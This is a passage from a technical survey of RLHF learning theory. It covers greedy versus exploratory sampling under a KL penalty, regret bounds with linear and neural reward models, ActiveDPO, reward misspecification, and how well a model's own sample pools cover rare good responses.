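Zhang and colleagues also compared sources for the two responses. When both came from the current policy, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model, it was −2.63. The win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%. The second setup also replaced the current policy with an older one, so the starting model may not account for the whole difference in reward. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a weak second response slows learning. It conflicts with XPO's theory, in which drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring enough when $\beta$ is small.

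### The case for sampling from the best guess

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty can make the deliberate exploration in all these methods unnecessary. The algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons, computes the optimal regularized policy for it, and draws one response from that policy and the other from the reference policy. It uses no exploration bonus or confidence bound, and the regularized regret of the learned policy still grows only as $\log T$.

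One reason is that the optimal policy never gives up on a response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does the normalizing sum $Z(x)$. Hence, for the optimal policy under any such reward function,

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

A learner that wrongly scores a response as terrible will still produce it now and then, so the raters can correct the mistake, whereas a greedy learner in an ordinary bandit may never try it again.

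The other reason is that small errors in the reward cause very little regret. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each 50%, and $\beta = 0.5$. If the learner overrates one of them by 0.2, its policy gives that response 60%, and the regularized regret is 0.0098. If it overrates the response by 0.1, the regret is 0.0025. Halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter because the regularized objective is flat around its maximum. Without the penalty, regret is usually proportional to the error.

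Reward errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ comparisons. If each round's regret is proportional to the error, total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If it is proportional to the squared error, total regret grows as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1T$, which is about $\log T$.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* had already used this flatness, but its algorithm, KL-UCB, observes numerical rewards and explores by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimate before computing the policy. The paper is therefore evidence that the KL penalty makes learning easier, but it doesn't show that exploration is unnecessary.

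### How the constants depend on the penalty

The bonus greatly reduces the constant in the regret bound. With high probability, KL-UCB's estimates are never below the true rewards, so the proof can bound regret by the squared error on responses from the current policy, the same kind of responses the learner collects data on. A greedy learner's estimates may be too high or too low, so its regret depends on the error under some policy between its own and the optimal one. The proof relates that error to the data using the limit on probability ratios, which introduces exponential factors into the constant.

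Wang and colleagues give a greedy bound that doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new data can surprise a class of reward functions. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features $d$. Leaving out logarithms, the bounds contain these factors:

| $\beta$, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Greedy, Wu and colleagues: $e^{1/\beta}$, times $d$ | Greedy, Wang and colleagues: $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ | KL-UCB: $1/\beta$, times $d$ |
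|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 109 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9 billion | 10 |

Wu and colleagues' figures are for comparisons, while the other two columns are for numerical rewards. Wang and colleagues also extend their result to comparisons. They conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and that optimism does when it is weak. By the formulas in the table, their greedy bound is smaller than KL-UCB's when $e^{2/\beta}$ is less than $d$. With 1,000 features, that means a $\beta$ above about 0.29.

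The exponential factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response with probability $p$. Always giving that response incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$, which a gain of 1 in reward outweighs only if $p$ is greater than $e^{-1/\beta}$. Responses rarer than this are not worth finding, but one just above the threshold is, and it may take about $e^{1/\beta}$ samples to find. Greedy sampling is efficient as $T$ grows, but Xie and colleagues' example shows that it can still need exponentially many rounds as $\beta$ shrinks.

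The usefulness of the greedy bound depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the range of rewards, and in practice $\beta$ is often relatively small. Xiong and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in an experiment where the average rewards of the trained models ranged from 0.27 to 2.67. Rewards of individual responses must vary at least that much. Dividing a range of 2.4 by 0.1 gives an exponent of 24, and $e^{24}$ is about 26 billion. With a factor that large, the bound doesn't guarantee anything useful for a realistic labeling budget.

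A weak penalty also delays the benefit of logarithmic regret. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study $K$ options with numerical payoffs. They prove that regret must grow at least as fast as $(K/\beta)\log T$ on some problems, and that when the penalty is weak it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit. Ignoring constants, with 100 options, $(K/\beta)\log T$ falls below $\sqrt{KT}$ after about 8,000 rounds when $\beta = 1$, and after about 400 million when $\beta = 0.01$.

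The simulations by Wu and colleagues don't cover this difficult case. They used six responses and $\beta = 1$, so the optimal policy could never make a response more than 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy did. Greedy sampling and optimism performed almost equally, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret as the rounds went on.

Deliberate exploration is therefore most likely to help when the penalty is weak relative to the rewards and the reference policy rarely writes the best responses. If the team wants only a modest change, such as a different tone, to a model that already writes good responses fairly often, sampling from the current best guess is probably enough. Unlike choosing among finished samples, adding a bonus to the training loss can make the model more likely to write rare responses, but the model still has to write such a response before anyone can compare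 it.

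## From linear rewards to neural reward models

Most regret bounds for learning from comparisons assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In practice, reward models are neural networks, and they also differ from the theory in other ways. Li and colleagues explicitly state the assumptions about features and weights in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, and the proofs also rely on assumptions about the raters and the fitting.

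| Assumption in the linear theorems | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| The features are known and never change. | Training usually adjusts every layer, so the features change with each update. |
| Some choice of weights gives exactly the true reward. | The network approximates what raters want, with errors of unknown size. |
| The weights have a known maximum length. | Often nothing caps the scale of the rewards. |
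| Each answer is an independent draw, and all raters share one reward function. | Raters disagree, and each one brings the same habits to many pairs. |
| The estimate is the exact best fit to all comparisons so far. | Gradient descent stops early, and some methods use only recent comparisons. |

The maximum length limits the range of rewards, and the constant $\kappa$ in the regret bounds grows exponentially with that range. Without a maximum length, the fitted reward of a response that wins all its comparisons keeps rising for as long as training continues.

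The assumption of a shared reward function can fail even when the reward model fits the data perfectly. Suppose a third of raters value a blunt answer 5 higher than a gentle one, and the rest value the gentle one 1.5 higher. On average, the blunt answer's reward is 0.67 higher. But it wins only 45% of comparisons, so a reward model that matches these choice rates exactly ranks the gentle answer first, and more comparisons only increase the confidence in that ranking. One can doubt whether rewards are comparable across people, but the theorems measure regret against a single reward function, so applying them requires taking some position on this.

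Researchers have extended the theory in several ways, but almost all of the extensions still require the true function to be among those the learner considers.

### General classes and the eluder dimension

One can replace the weights with any class of reward functions. After some comparisons, the learner keeps every function in the class that fits the answers nearly as well as the best fit $\hat r$. Its uncertainty about a pair, $w(y,y')$, is the most that any two of the kept functions differ on the reward difference between $y$ and $y'$.

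GINOP, the algorithm by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, compares the pair with the largest $\hat r(y) + \hat r(y') + w(y,y')$. A short argument shows why this controls regret. Let $(y_t, y_t')$ be the chosen pair and $w_t$ its uncertainty. Swapping $y_t'$ for the best response $y^*$ can't raise the score, so

$$\hat r(y^*) + w(y^*, y_t) \;\le\; \hat r(y_t') + w_t .$$

If the true reward is among the functions kept, the true lead of $y^*$ over $y_t$ is at most $\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(y_t) + w(y^*, y_t)$. Combining the two gives

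$$g(y_t) \le \hat r(y_t') - \hat r(y_t) + w_t, \qquad g(y_t') \le \hat r(y_t) - \hat r(y_t') + w_t ,$$

where the second inequality follows by exchanging the roles of the two responses. The estimates cancel in the average, so average-reward regret in each round is at most $w_t$.

We still need to limit how often $w_t$ can be large. The elliptical potential lemma does this for linear rewards. For general classes, the usual tool is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. A query is $\varepsilon$-independent of the earlier queries if two functions in the class differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on it, even though their squared differences on the earlier queries sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every query is $\varepsilon'$-independent of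 the ones before it. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes it as the number of worst-case mistakes a learner has to make to identify the function.

When the reward is linear in two features, a learner that knows the effect of each feature can predict every other comparison, so the sequence is short. For linear rewards with any number of features, the length of the sequence is the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

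Now suppose there are 1,000 responses, plus a standard response with a reward of 0. Either all 1,000 have a reward of 0, or exactly one has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. This class of reward functions has only 1,001 members, but its eluder dimension is at least 1,000 because comparing one response with the standard one reveals almost nothing about the other 999.

Write $d_E$ for the eluder dimension and $N$ for the number of functions in the class. (For an infinite class, $N$ is the number needed to approximate all the others closely.) Ignoring constants and other logarithms, GINOP's regret is at most of order

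$$\sqrt{d_E \,\log N \; T} \;+\; \kappa\, d_E^2 \log N .$$

For linear rewards, $d_E$ and $\log N$ are both of order $d$, which gives the earlier bound of $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. In the example with 1,001 functions, $\log N$ is only about 7, so nearly all the difficulty comes from $d_E$. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), an earlier paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, also has a regret bound polynomial in the eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues weight disagreements by the local slope of the logistic curve, because the unweighted dimension would bring $\kappa$ back into the first term.

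*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with an algorithm called SI-CDB. The algorithm first picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then a second response that has a high estimated reward or might do much better against the first than estimated. The proof requires both responses to be nearly optimal in most rounds, so that few comparisons are lopsided. This supports Chen and colleagues' case for improving the second response.

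For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, SI-CDB has regret of order $d\sqrt{BT}$ plus a term of order $d^2B^2/\sigma'(2B)^2$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. With 10 features and $B = 5$, the second term is about 1.2 trillion. The second term grows at most logarithmically with $T$, but it is so large that no labeling campaign will last long enough for the first term to exceed it.

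### Why the eluder dimension can be huge for neural networks

Even a single artificial neuron can reproduce the example of the 1,000 responses on a much larger scale. In a space of 512 dimensions, one can find more than 10 trillion vectors of length 1 such that the dot product of any two is below 0.5. Let each vector $u$ represent a response, and consider neurons that compute

$$\max(0,\; v \cdot u - 0.5),$$

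where $v$ is one of the same vectors. Such a neuron outputs 0.5 for its own response and 0 for all the others. The learner would have to check the responses one by one, so the eluder dimension exceeds 10 trillion. GINOP's bound would then be higher than the largest possible regret for at least trillions of rounds.

This is a worst case over all the functions that a network could represent. Gradient descent from a pretrained model probably doesn't find reward functions with isolated spikes, since a few labels on polite refusals usually change the scores of other polite refusals too. But the theorem covers every function that fits the data, including those that training is unlikely to find.

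Computation is also an obstacle, because both GINOP and SI-CDB search over all the functions that still fit the data, and nobody can do this exactly for a large network. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient methods for general function classes to future work, and Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes exact optimization.

### Very wide networks

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, avoid the search by using the theory of the neural tangent kernel. When a network's layers are extremely wide, training can fit the data while changing each weight only slightly. The output is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights:

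$$\hat r(x,y) \;\approx\; \nabla \hat r_0(x,y) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0) .$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, and $\nabla \hat r_0$ is the gradient of the network's output at those weights. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output changes when that weight changes slightly. It serves as the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$.

The learner can now build a data matrix $V$ from differences between gradients and compute uncertainty as in the linear case. Let $z$ be the gradient difference for a new pair, divided by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width of the layers. With high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference is at most

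$$c\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}} + 2\varepsilon_m, \qquad \varepsilon_m \propto \frac{\sqrt{\log m}}{m^{1/6}}\; D^3\, t^{4/3},$$

where $D$ is the number of layers, $t$ is the number of comparisons, and $c$ grows with $\kappa$. The first term is the familiar confidence width. The second is the error from treating the network as linear, and it shrinks so slowly that halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide.

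The algorithm NDB-UCB pairs the response with the highest estimated reward with the one that has the largest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty relative to the first. A variant, NDB-TS, picks the second response by Thompson sampling. Both have a regret of order $\kappa \tilde d \sqrt{T}$, plus a term that depends on how complicated the reward is. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many directions the gradient differences cover across all pairs available in the $T$ rounds. Regret grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which Verma and colleagues assume.

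Among other conditions, the theorem requires the width $m$ to be at least $T^{14}$, up to logarithms and other factors. For $T = 1{,}000$ comparisons, that is $10^{42}$ units per layer, while the layers of large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands. The theorem also assumes that no two inputs are identical. A language model's samples often include near-copies of the same answer, which raise the required width further.

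Even if a network met these conditions, the theory would describe a network whose features barely change during training. It therefore extends the linear theory to a very rich set of fixed features, but doesn't cover a reward model that learns new features from the comparisons.

Verma and colleagues' experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, far outside the range the theorem covers. They also recomputed the gradients as the network trained, whereas the theory uses the gradients at the start of training. Each round had five options, each with five random features, and the reward was either $10(x\cdot\theta)^2$ or $\cos(3x\cdot\theta)$. Over 20 repetitions, both neural algorithms had much lower regret than three linear methods, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The linear methods could not fit either function, because both functions give $x$ and $-x$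 the same reward, while a linear reward gives them opposite ones. In a later experiment by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, with a cosine reward and 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than NDB-UCB and NDB-TS over 2,000 rounds.

### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, apply the gradient idea to language models trained with DPO. They take the policy's implicit reward and ask about the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

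$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

The gradient of a pair shows which weights a label on that pair would change. The rule favors pairs whose labels would change the weights in directions that earlier labels have not covered.

A gradient with billions of entries is too large to store for every response, so ActiveDPO computes gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model's. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Shorter vectors gave worse results, and longer ones gave no gain. The learner also updates $V$ after every pick so that it doesn't fill a batch with similar pairs. It scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a response's length affects its chance of being selected. The paper is inconsistent about whether this bias favors short or long responses.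 Rescaling clearly helped on question answering but barely helped on Reddit summaries.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with three models (Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B) on Reddit summaries and on long answers from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the learner picked 50 pairs to be labeled. ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than random selection, Das and colleagues' APO, and APL, which selects pairs by their implicit rewards. APL was worse than random selection on Llama-2.

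The comparison with random selection is the most informative. APO used the original pool of responses, while the other methods used new responses from the model as it improved, so APO's lower scores may have little to do with how it picks pairs. The same reward model served as both rater and judge, and it scored responses to only 100 prompts. By the last round on Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B did about equally well with any of the methods. Lin and colleagues observe that the choice of selection rule tends to matter less for larger models, which is discouraging for using these methods on much larger ones.

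The theoretical support is also incomplete. The error bound applies to fully connected networks that meet the earlier width conditions. For transformers, other researchers have proved that the tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. But nobody has proved in general that the trained network then makes the predictions the kernel implies, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Their selection rule also ignores whether either response could be the best, so even a perfect error bound wouldn't give a regret bound.

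### Reduction to regression

Another approach is to assume that a learner can fit a good predictor, then work out what the learner can do with it. Theorists call the fitting routine a regression oracle. An offline oracle takes a whole dataset and returns a predictor, as in ordinary supervised training. An online oracle's task is harder because it must predict one answer at a time with a small total error, even if an adversary picks the inputs. Saha and Krishnamurthy built their dueling bandit algorithm on an online oracle. Efficient online oracles exist for linear functions and some other classes, but not for complex classes in general.

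For ordinary bandits with numerical rewards, *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) shows that an offline oracle is enough. With $K$ options and $N$ candidate reward functions, the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ over $T$ rounds and refits its predictor only about $\log T$ times, or roughly 20 times in a million rounds.

*Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) extends this approach to comparisons. It doesn't assume a reward function, so preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and it measures best-response regret. With $K$ responses, regret is of order $K\sqrt{T}$, plus a term from the oracle's prediction errors. For a continuous space of responses, it is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, the first guarantee of this kind with an offline oracle. In simulations, the algorithm had much lower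 regret than earlier methods.

The result is attractive because teams already know how to fit neural networks to a dataset, and the bound contains no eluder dimension. But the bound grows with the number of responses, $K$. In the class with 1,001 functions, a learner still has to try 1,000 responses to find the good one, however well it can fit data. If a language model supplies 100 candidates, $K\sqrt{T}$ is larger than $T$ for the first 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is vacuous until then. The bound for continuous spaces avoids this problem, but Saha and Schapire present their rates as results for special classes.

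The oracle also has to be accurate on the prompts and responses the learner uses it to evaluate. Offline regression guarantees small errors on data like the training data, but the data changes whenever the learner changes how it chooses responses. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees with offline oracles required prompts to be independent draws from one distribution. A chat service doesn't meet this requirement, because its prompts change with the news and the school year.

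### One-pass reward modeling

Li and colleagues keep the features fixed and reduce the computation instead. They learn only the weights of a new last layer on a pretrained language model. The standard estimate requires refitting to all past comparisons every time a label arrives. For 100,000 labels, this adds up to processing about 5 billion comparisons, even if each fit needs only one pass.

Their method uses each comparison once. If $z_t$ is the feature difference and $o_t$ the outcome, the update is, in outline,

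$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \mathcal{H}_t^{-1} \big(\sigma(\theta_t \cdot z_t) - o_t\big)\, z_t ,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The matrix $\mathcal{H}_t$ is like the data matrix $V$, but it gives each comparison a weight equal to the slope of the logistic curve at that point. The step is small in directions that informative comparisons have already covered.

Running time now grows linearly with the number of labels, and storage stays constant. For a deployed service, regret is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, compared with $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ for Saha's algorithm. When the learner can choose prompts and responses during training, the guarantee has the same rate as APO's. Li and colleagues also used the method to train and deploy Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and report that the results agree with the theory.

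This makes the linear theory practical for a live service if the features are good enough. The matrix still has $d^2$ entries, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, which is manageable. A bigger drawback is that teams can't switch to better features later if they discard the old comparisons, because the stored matrix describes only the old features.

### When no function in the class is right

All of these guarantees weaken if the class doesn't contain the true reward. Suppose the best function in the class, $\bar r$, is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response, and the learner has found it. The learner picks the response $\hat y$ that $\bar r$ ranks highest, so

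$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; \big[\bar r(y^*) + \varepsilon\big] - \big[\bar r(\hat y) - \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; 2\varepsilon .$$

The loss can recur in every round, which gives a regret of up to $2\varepsilon T$. This regret can keep growing at the same rate, unlike the regret from learning, whose growth slows over time.

Consider a model with one feature, the length of a response. A short response has length 1 and a true reward of 0, a medium one has length 2 and a reward of 0.6, and a long one has length 3 and a reward of 0.5. A straight line can match these rewards to within 0.175. But any linear reward increases or decreases steadily with length, so it cannot rank the medium response first. A learner that settles on the long response loses 0.1 per round. If its regret from learning is $10\sqrt{T}$, the loss from the wrong model equals that regret after 10,000 rounds and is ten times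 as large after a million.

The choice of comparisons can also hide the problem. Uncertainty about a pair in this model is proportional to the difference in length, so Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair compares short with long after its random opening phase. The long response wins 62% of the time, so the fitted model adds about 0.25 to the reward for each unit of length. The algorithm then drops the other two responses and shows only the long one from then on. By that point, the model predicts with high confidence that long beats medium 56% of the time, although the algorithm has hardly compared them and the true figure is 47.5%. Random pairs wouldn't make a linear model rank the medium response first either, but they would include direct comparisons of medium and long, and a few hundred of those would show that the predictions are wrong.

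An unusual response, such as a rambling answer with length 10 and a reward of −1, makes things worse. The widest pair is now the short response and the rambling one, and the short response wins 73% of the time. The learner estimates that reward falls with length, keeps only the short response, and loses 0.6 per round. By seeking uncertainty, it has chosen the response on which the linear approximation is worst. This is a general risk, because responses far from the rest in feature space have large uncertainty and are also where an approximation is most likely to fail.

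Optimism has a related weakness, since the model often overrates the top-scoring response in a large pool. If 100 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring response is overrated by 1.25 on average. When the error comes from a lack of data, a few lost comparisons correct it, which is how optimism is supposed to work. But if the features capture a confident tone and not factual accuracy, confident answers get the same score whether they are true or false. Each loss by a false one then lowers the score of the true ones as well, and the learner can't separate them.

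Flawed labels affect the guarantees similarly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies learning from several sources whose preferences deviate from the true ones, and its bound includes an additive term for the cumulative deviation. Occasional deviations therefore add little, but if every source is off by a fixed amount in every round, the total grows in proportion to $T$.

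A richer class of reward models reduces approximation error but takes longer to learn. Suppose a simple class has a regret of $10\sqrt{T} + 0.1T$, and a rich class that contains the true reward function has a regret of $100\sqrt{T}$. After 100,000 comparisons, the simple class has a regret of about 13,000 and the rich one about 32,000. The rich class has lower regret only after 810,000 comparisons. With a typical labeling budget, training small heads on a frozen model may therefore be sensible even though its features are imperfect.

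### Disagreement and real error

Practical methods usually measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, and no theorem here connects that disagreement to the error of a fully trained network. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data but not an error that every member shares. In the length example, the linear models in an ensemble trained on short and long responses would all wrongly agree that long beats medium.

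Gleave and Irving ran the most direct test so far. They fine-tuned each member of their ensemble and found that disagreement was only weakly related to actual errors. Dwaracherla and colleagues got better results on joint predictions, but their heads used features from a frozen model, so the test doesn't show what happens when the features change too. Lin and colleagues do train the language model in ActiveDPO, and its gains over random selection suggest that gradient differences contain some useful information. But they measured the rewards of the final responses and didn't check whether the pairs with the highest uncertainty were the ones the model got wrong.

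## What a pool of the model's own samples cannot reveal

A good estimate of uncertainty helps a learner choose among the responses it has. The regret theorems compare the learner's choices with the best of all possible responses, but practical methods choose from a small pool that the language model generates for each prompt. SEA and AERO use 20 samples, and Dwaracherla and colleagues use 100. If the pool doesn't contain the best kind of answer, raters won't see it under any selection rule.

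### How often a rare response turns up

Suppose the model produces some type of response to a prompt, such as a proof by an unusual method, with probability $p$. A pool of $N$ independent samples contains at least one such response with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Share of samples, $p$ | Chance in a pool of 16 | Chance in a pool of 100 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% | 29 |
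| 0.01 | 15% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 30,000 |

Let $\hat y$ be the best response in the pool. The shortfall of any response $y$ that the learner shows is then

$$g(y) = \big[r(x,y^*) - r(x,\hat y)\big] + \big[r(x,\hat y) - r(x,y)\big].$$

The selection rule affects only the second bracket. Saha's proof, for instance, requires that the learner could have picked $y^*$, so when the learner picks from a pool, the proof bounds only the shortfall against $\hat y$. If the rare type's reward is 1 higher than that of any other response and $p = 0.0001$, the first bracket averages 0.99 with a pool of 100. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds 9,900 to the regret under any selection rule, even when regret counts only the better response of each pair.

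A pool does help when it contains the rare type. Over 10,000 prompts, passively sampling two responses per prompt would show raters the type about twice. With a pool of 100 responses per prompt, about 100 of the pools would contain it. A rule that picked it every time would give raters 50 times as many chances to judge it, which might be enough for a reward model that generalizes across prompts. But the rule would have to pick a type that hardly any labels cover, which is a reason to use uncertainty estimates as well as a reward score.

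Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that a model might write millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and that human feedback could identify it. Their experiment was very unlikely to find such an idea, because it chose from pools of 100 samples, and a one-in-a-million idea would appear in only one pool out of 10,000. Their test would not show that such ideas were missed, because it also picks from 100 samples of the same model. A type of response with $p = 0.0001$ would appear for only about 20 of the 2,048 test prompts, so a reward model that could not judge its value would score almost as well as one that could.

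### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, connect this problem to the cost of learning. They measure how well the reference policy covers the optimal KL-regularized policy $\pi^*$ by the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

This is roughly the number of samples a team must draw from the reference policy before a high-reward response turns up by chance. It describes the team's actual model, whereas coverability, which appears in XPO's bound, depends on whether any distribution could cover all the candidate policies.

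The coefficient depends on the penalty $\beta$ as well as on the model. Treat the rare type as a single response with $p = 0.0001$ and a reward 1 higher than all the others:

| $\beta$ | Probability under the optimal policy | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 146 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6,900 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 10,000 |

Under a strong penalty, a response this rare is hardly worth finding. As the penalty weakens, $C$ approaches $1/p$.

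Since $C$ is a maximum, one obscure response can make it enormous. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the probability that a response from the target policy is at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model. Suppose that 99% of the target policy's responses are at most 20 times as likely as under the model, and the other 1% are a million times as likely. Then $C$ is a million, but the finer measure at $N = 100$ is 1%. For tasks where a response is either right or wrong, the paper proves that this measure determines, up to constants, how far best-of-$N$ sampling can fall short of the target policy. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the measure predicted success at large $N$ better than KL divergence did, and coverage sometimes got worse during training while KL divergence kept improving.

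### What Foster and colleagues prove

Foster and colleagues count labels and samples separately. Their learner can get responses only by sampling from the reference policy or from other policies in a class where log-probabilities are linear in some features. They assume numerical rewards.

Their first theorem shows that good coverage is necessary for cheap computation. Imagine a single prompt to which the reference policy almost always gives a useless response, and very rarely a hidden one with a reward of 1. The learner can draw samples until the hidden response appears, which takes about $C$ of them. Or it can try other policies in the hope that one of them favors the hidden response, but the number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Unless the learner labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples is therefore at least of order

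$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, the second term is about 22,000, and the first term reaches that size at 8,000 features. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is 148, so the theorem is a serious obstacle only when the penalty is weak.

The number of labels doesn't have to grow with $C$, however. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in two phases:

1. For each prompt, it keeps drawing pairs from the reference policy until the width $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ of a pair exceeds a threshold, and asks for rewards only on that pair. By the elliptical potential lemma, this can happen only a limited number of times, however many pairs it draws.
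2. It fits a reward function and samples from the corresponding policy, except that it sets the estimated reward difference to zero wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty. It produces these samples by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws.

Ignoring logarithms, for rewards with a range of 1 and a final shortfall of $\epsilon \le \beta$, the number of labels is of order $d^2/(\beta\epsilon)$, and the number of samples is of order $C/\beta^2$ times the square of the number of labels. With 10 features and $\beta = \epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 10,000 labels and, for the rare response above with $C = 6{,}900$, about 70 trillion samples. The finished policy has to draw about $C$ samples for every answer, so a chat service could hardly use it. Using comparisons instead of numerical rewards would multiply the number of labels by a factor exponential in the range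 of rewards.

The third result is about methods that explore by training a policy in the class and sampling from it, as online DPO and XPO do. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such method can keep both its number of labels and its running time polynomial, even if the running time is allowed to grow with $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Method | Can labels stay low when coverage is poor? | Does it run efficiently when coverage is good? |
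|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | No | Yes |
| XPO | Yes | Not in the worst case |
| SpannerSampling | Yes | Yes, in theory |

The difficulty with XPO is finding the exact minimum of its loss. The proof of this difficulty builds a hard logic problem into the features, so real language tasks may be easier.

Exploring step by step can make the coverage requirement much weaker. Suppose a good answer requires 20 choices in a row, and the reference policy makes each one half as often as the optimal policy does. The coverage coefficient is $2^{20}$, about a million, for whole responses, but 2 for individual steps. If the optimal policy also has a simple form at every step, Foster and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm can work with the smaller coefficient. They describe this result as a proof of concept, and it suggests that a team could branch from promising partial answers, such as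 a correct first lemma, without waiting for a complete proof to appear by chance.

### Responses missing from DPO's training data

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) examines what happens to responses that never enter a comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 60% of the time, B 39.99% and C 0.01%, and every comparison is between A and B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that almost never gives C, as long as the ratio of A to B is the same in both.

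In practice, training starts from the reference policy and tends to leave C at its reference probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that a small gradient step raises a response's probability if it wins more often than the policy predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. The probability of a response that appears in no comparison doesn't change. An excellent response that starts out rare therefore stays rare if it is outside the data, and a bad one can stay common.

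The theorem doesn't account for how training on one response affects similar ones. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner also rose, while unrelated responses hardly changed. So training on ordinary clear explanations may also make an unusually clear one more likely. But with many pairs, the same effect lowered the probabilities of many winning responses, so a team can't rely on it to make only good responses more likely.

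Their language model experiment gives modest evidence that better training data helps. They replaced the preferred answers in an existing dataset with the highest-scoring samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO 52.7% of the time. After a second round with fresh samples, the new policy beat the first-round policy 52.1% of the time and ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 52.7% and 52.1% would imply about 55% against ordinary DPO, not 58.6%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

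### Letting the pool move with the policy

Online training can make a rare response more common. Suppose that a response starts with a 0.0001 share of the model's samples and each round of training multiplies that share by ten. The chance that a pool of 100 samples contains it would then be about 1%, 10%, 63% and nearly 100% in successive rounds. The first round is the hardest because the learner has to find the response while it is still rare.

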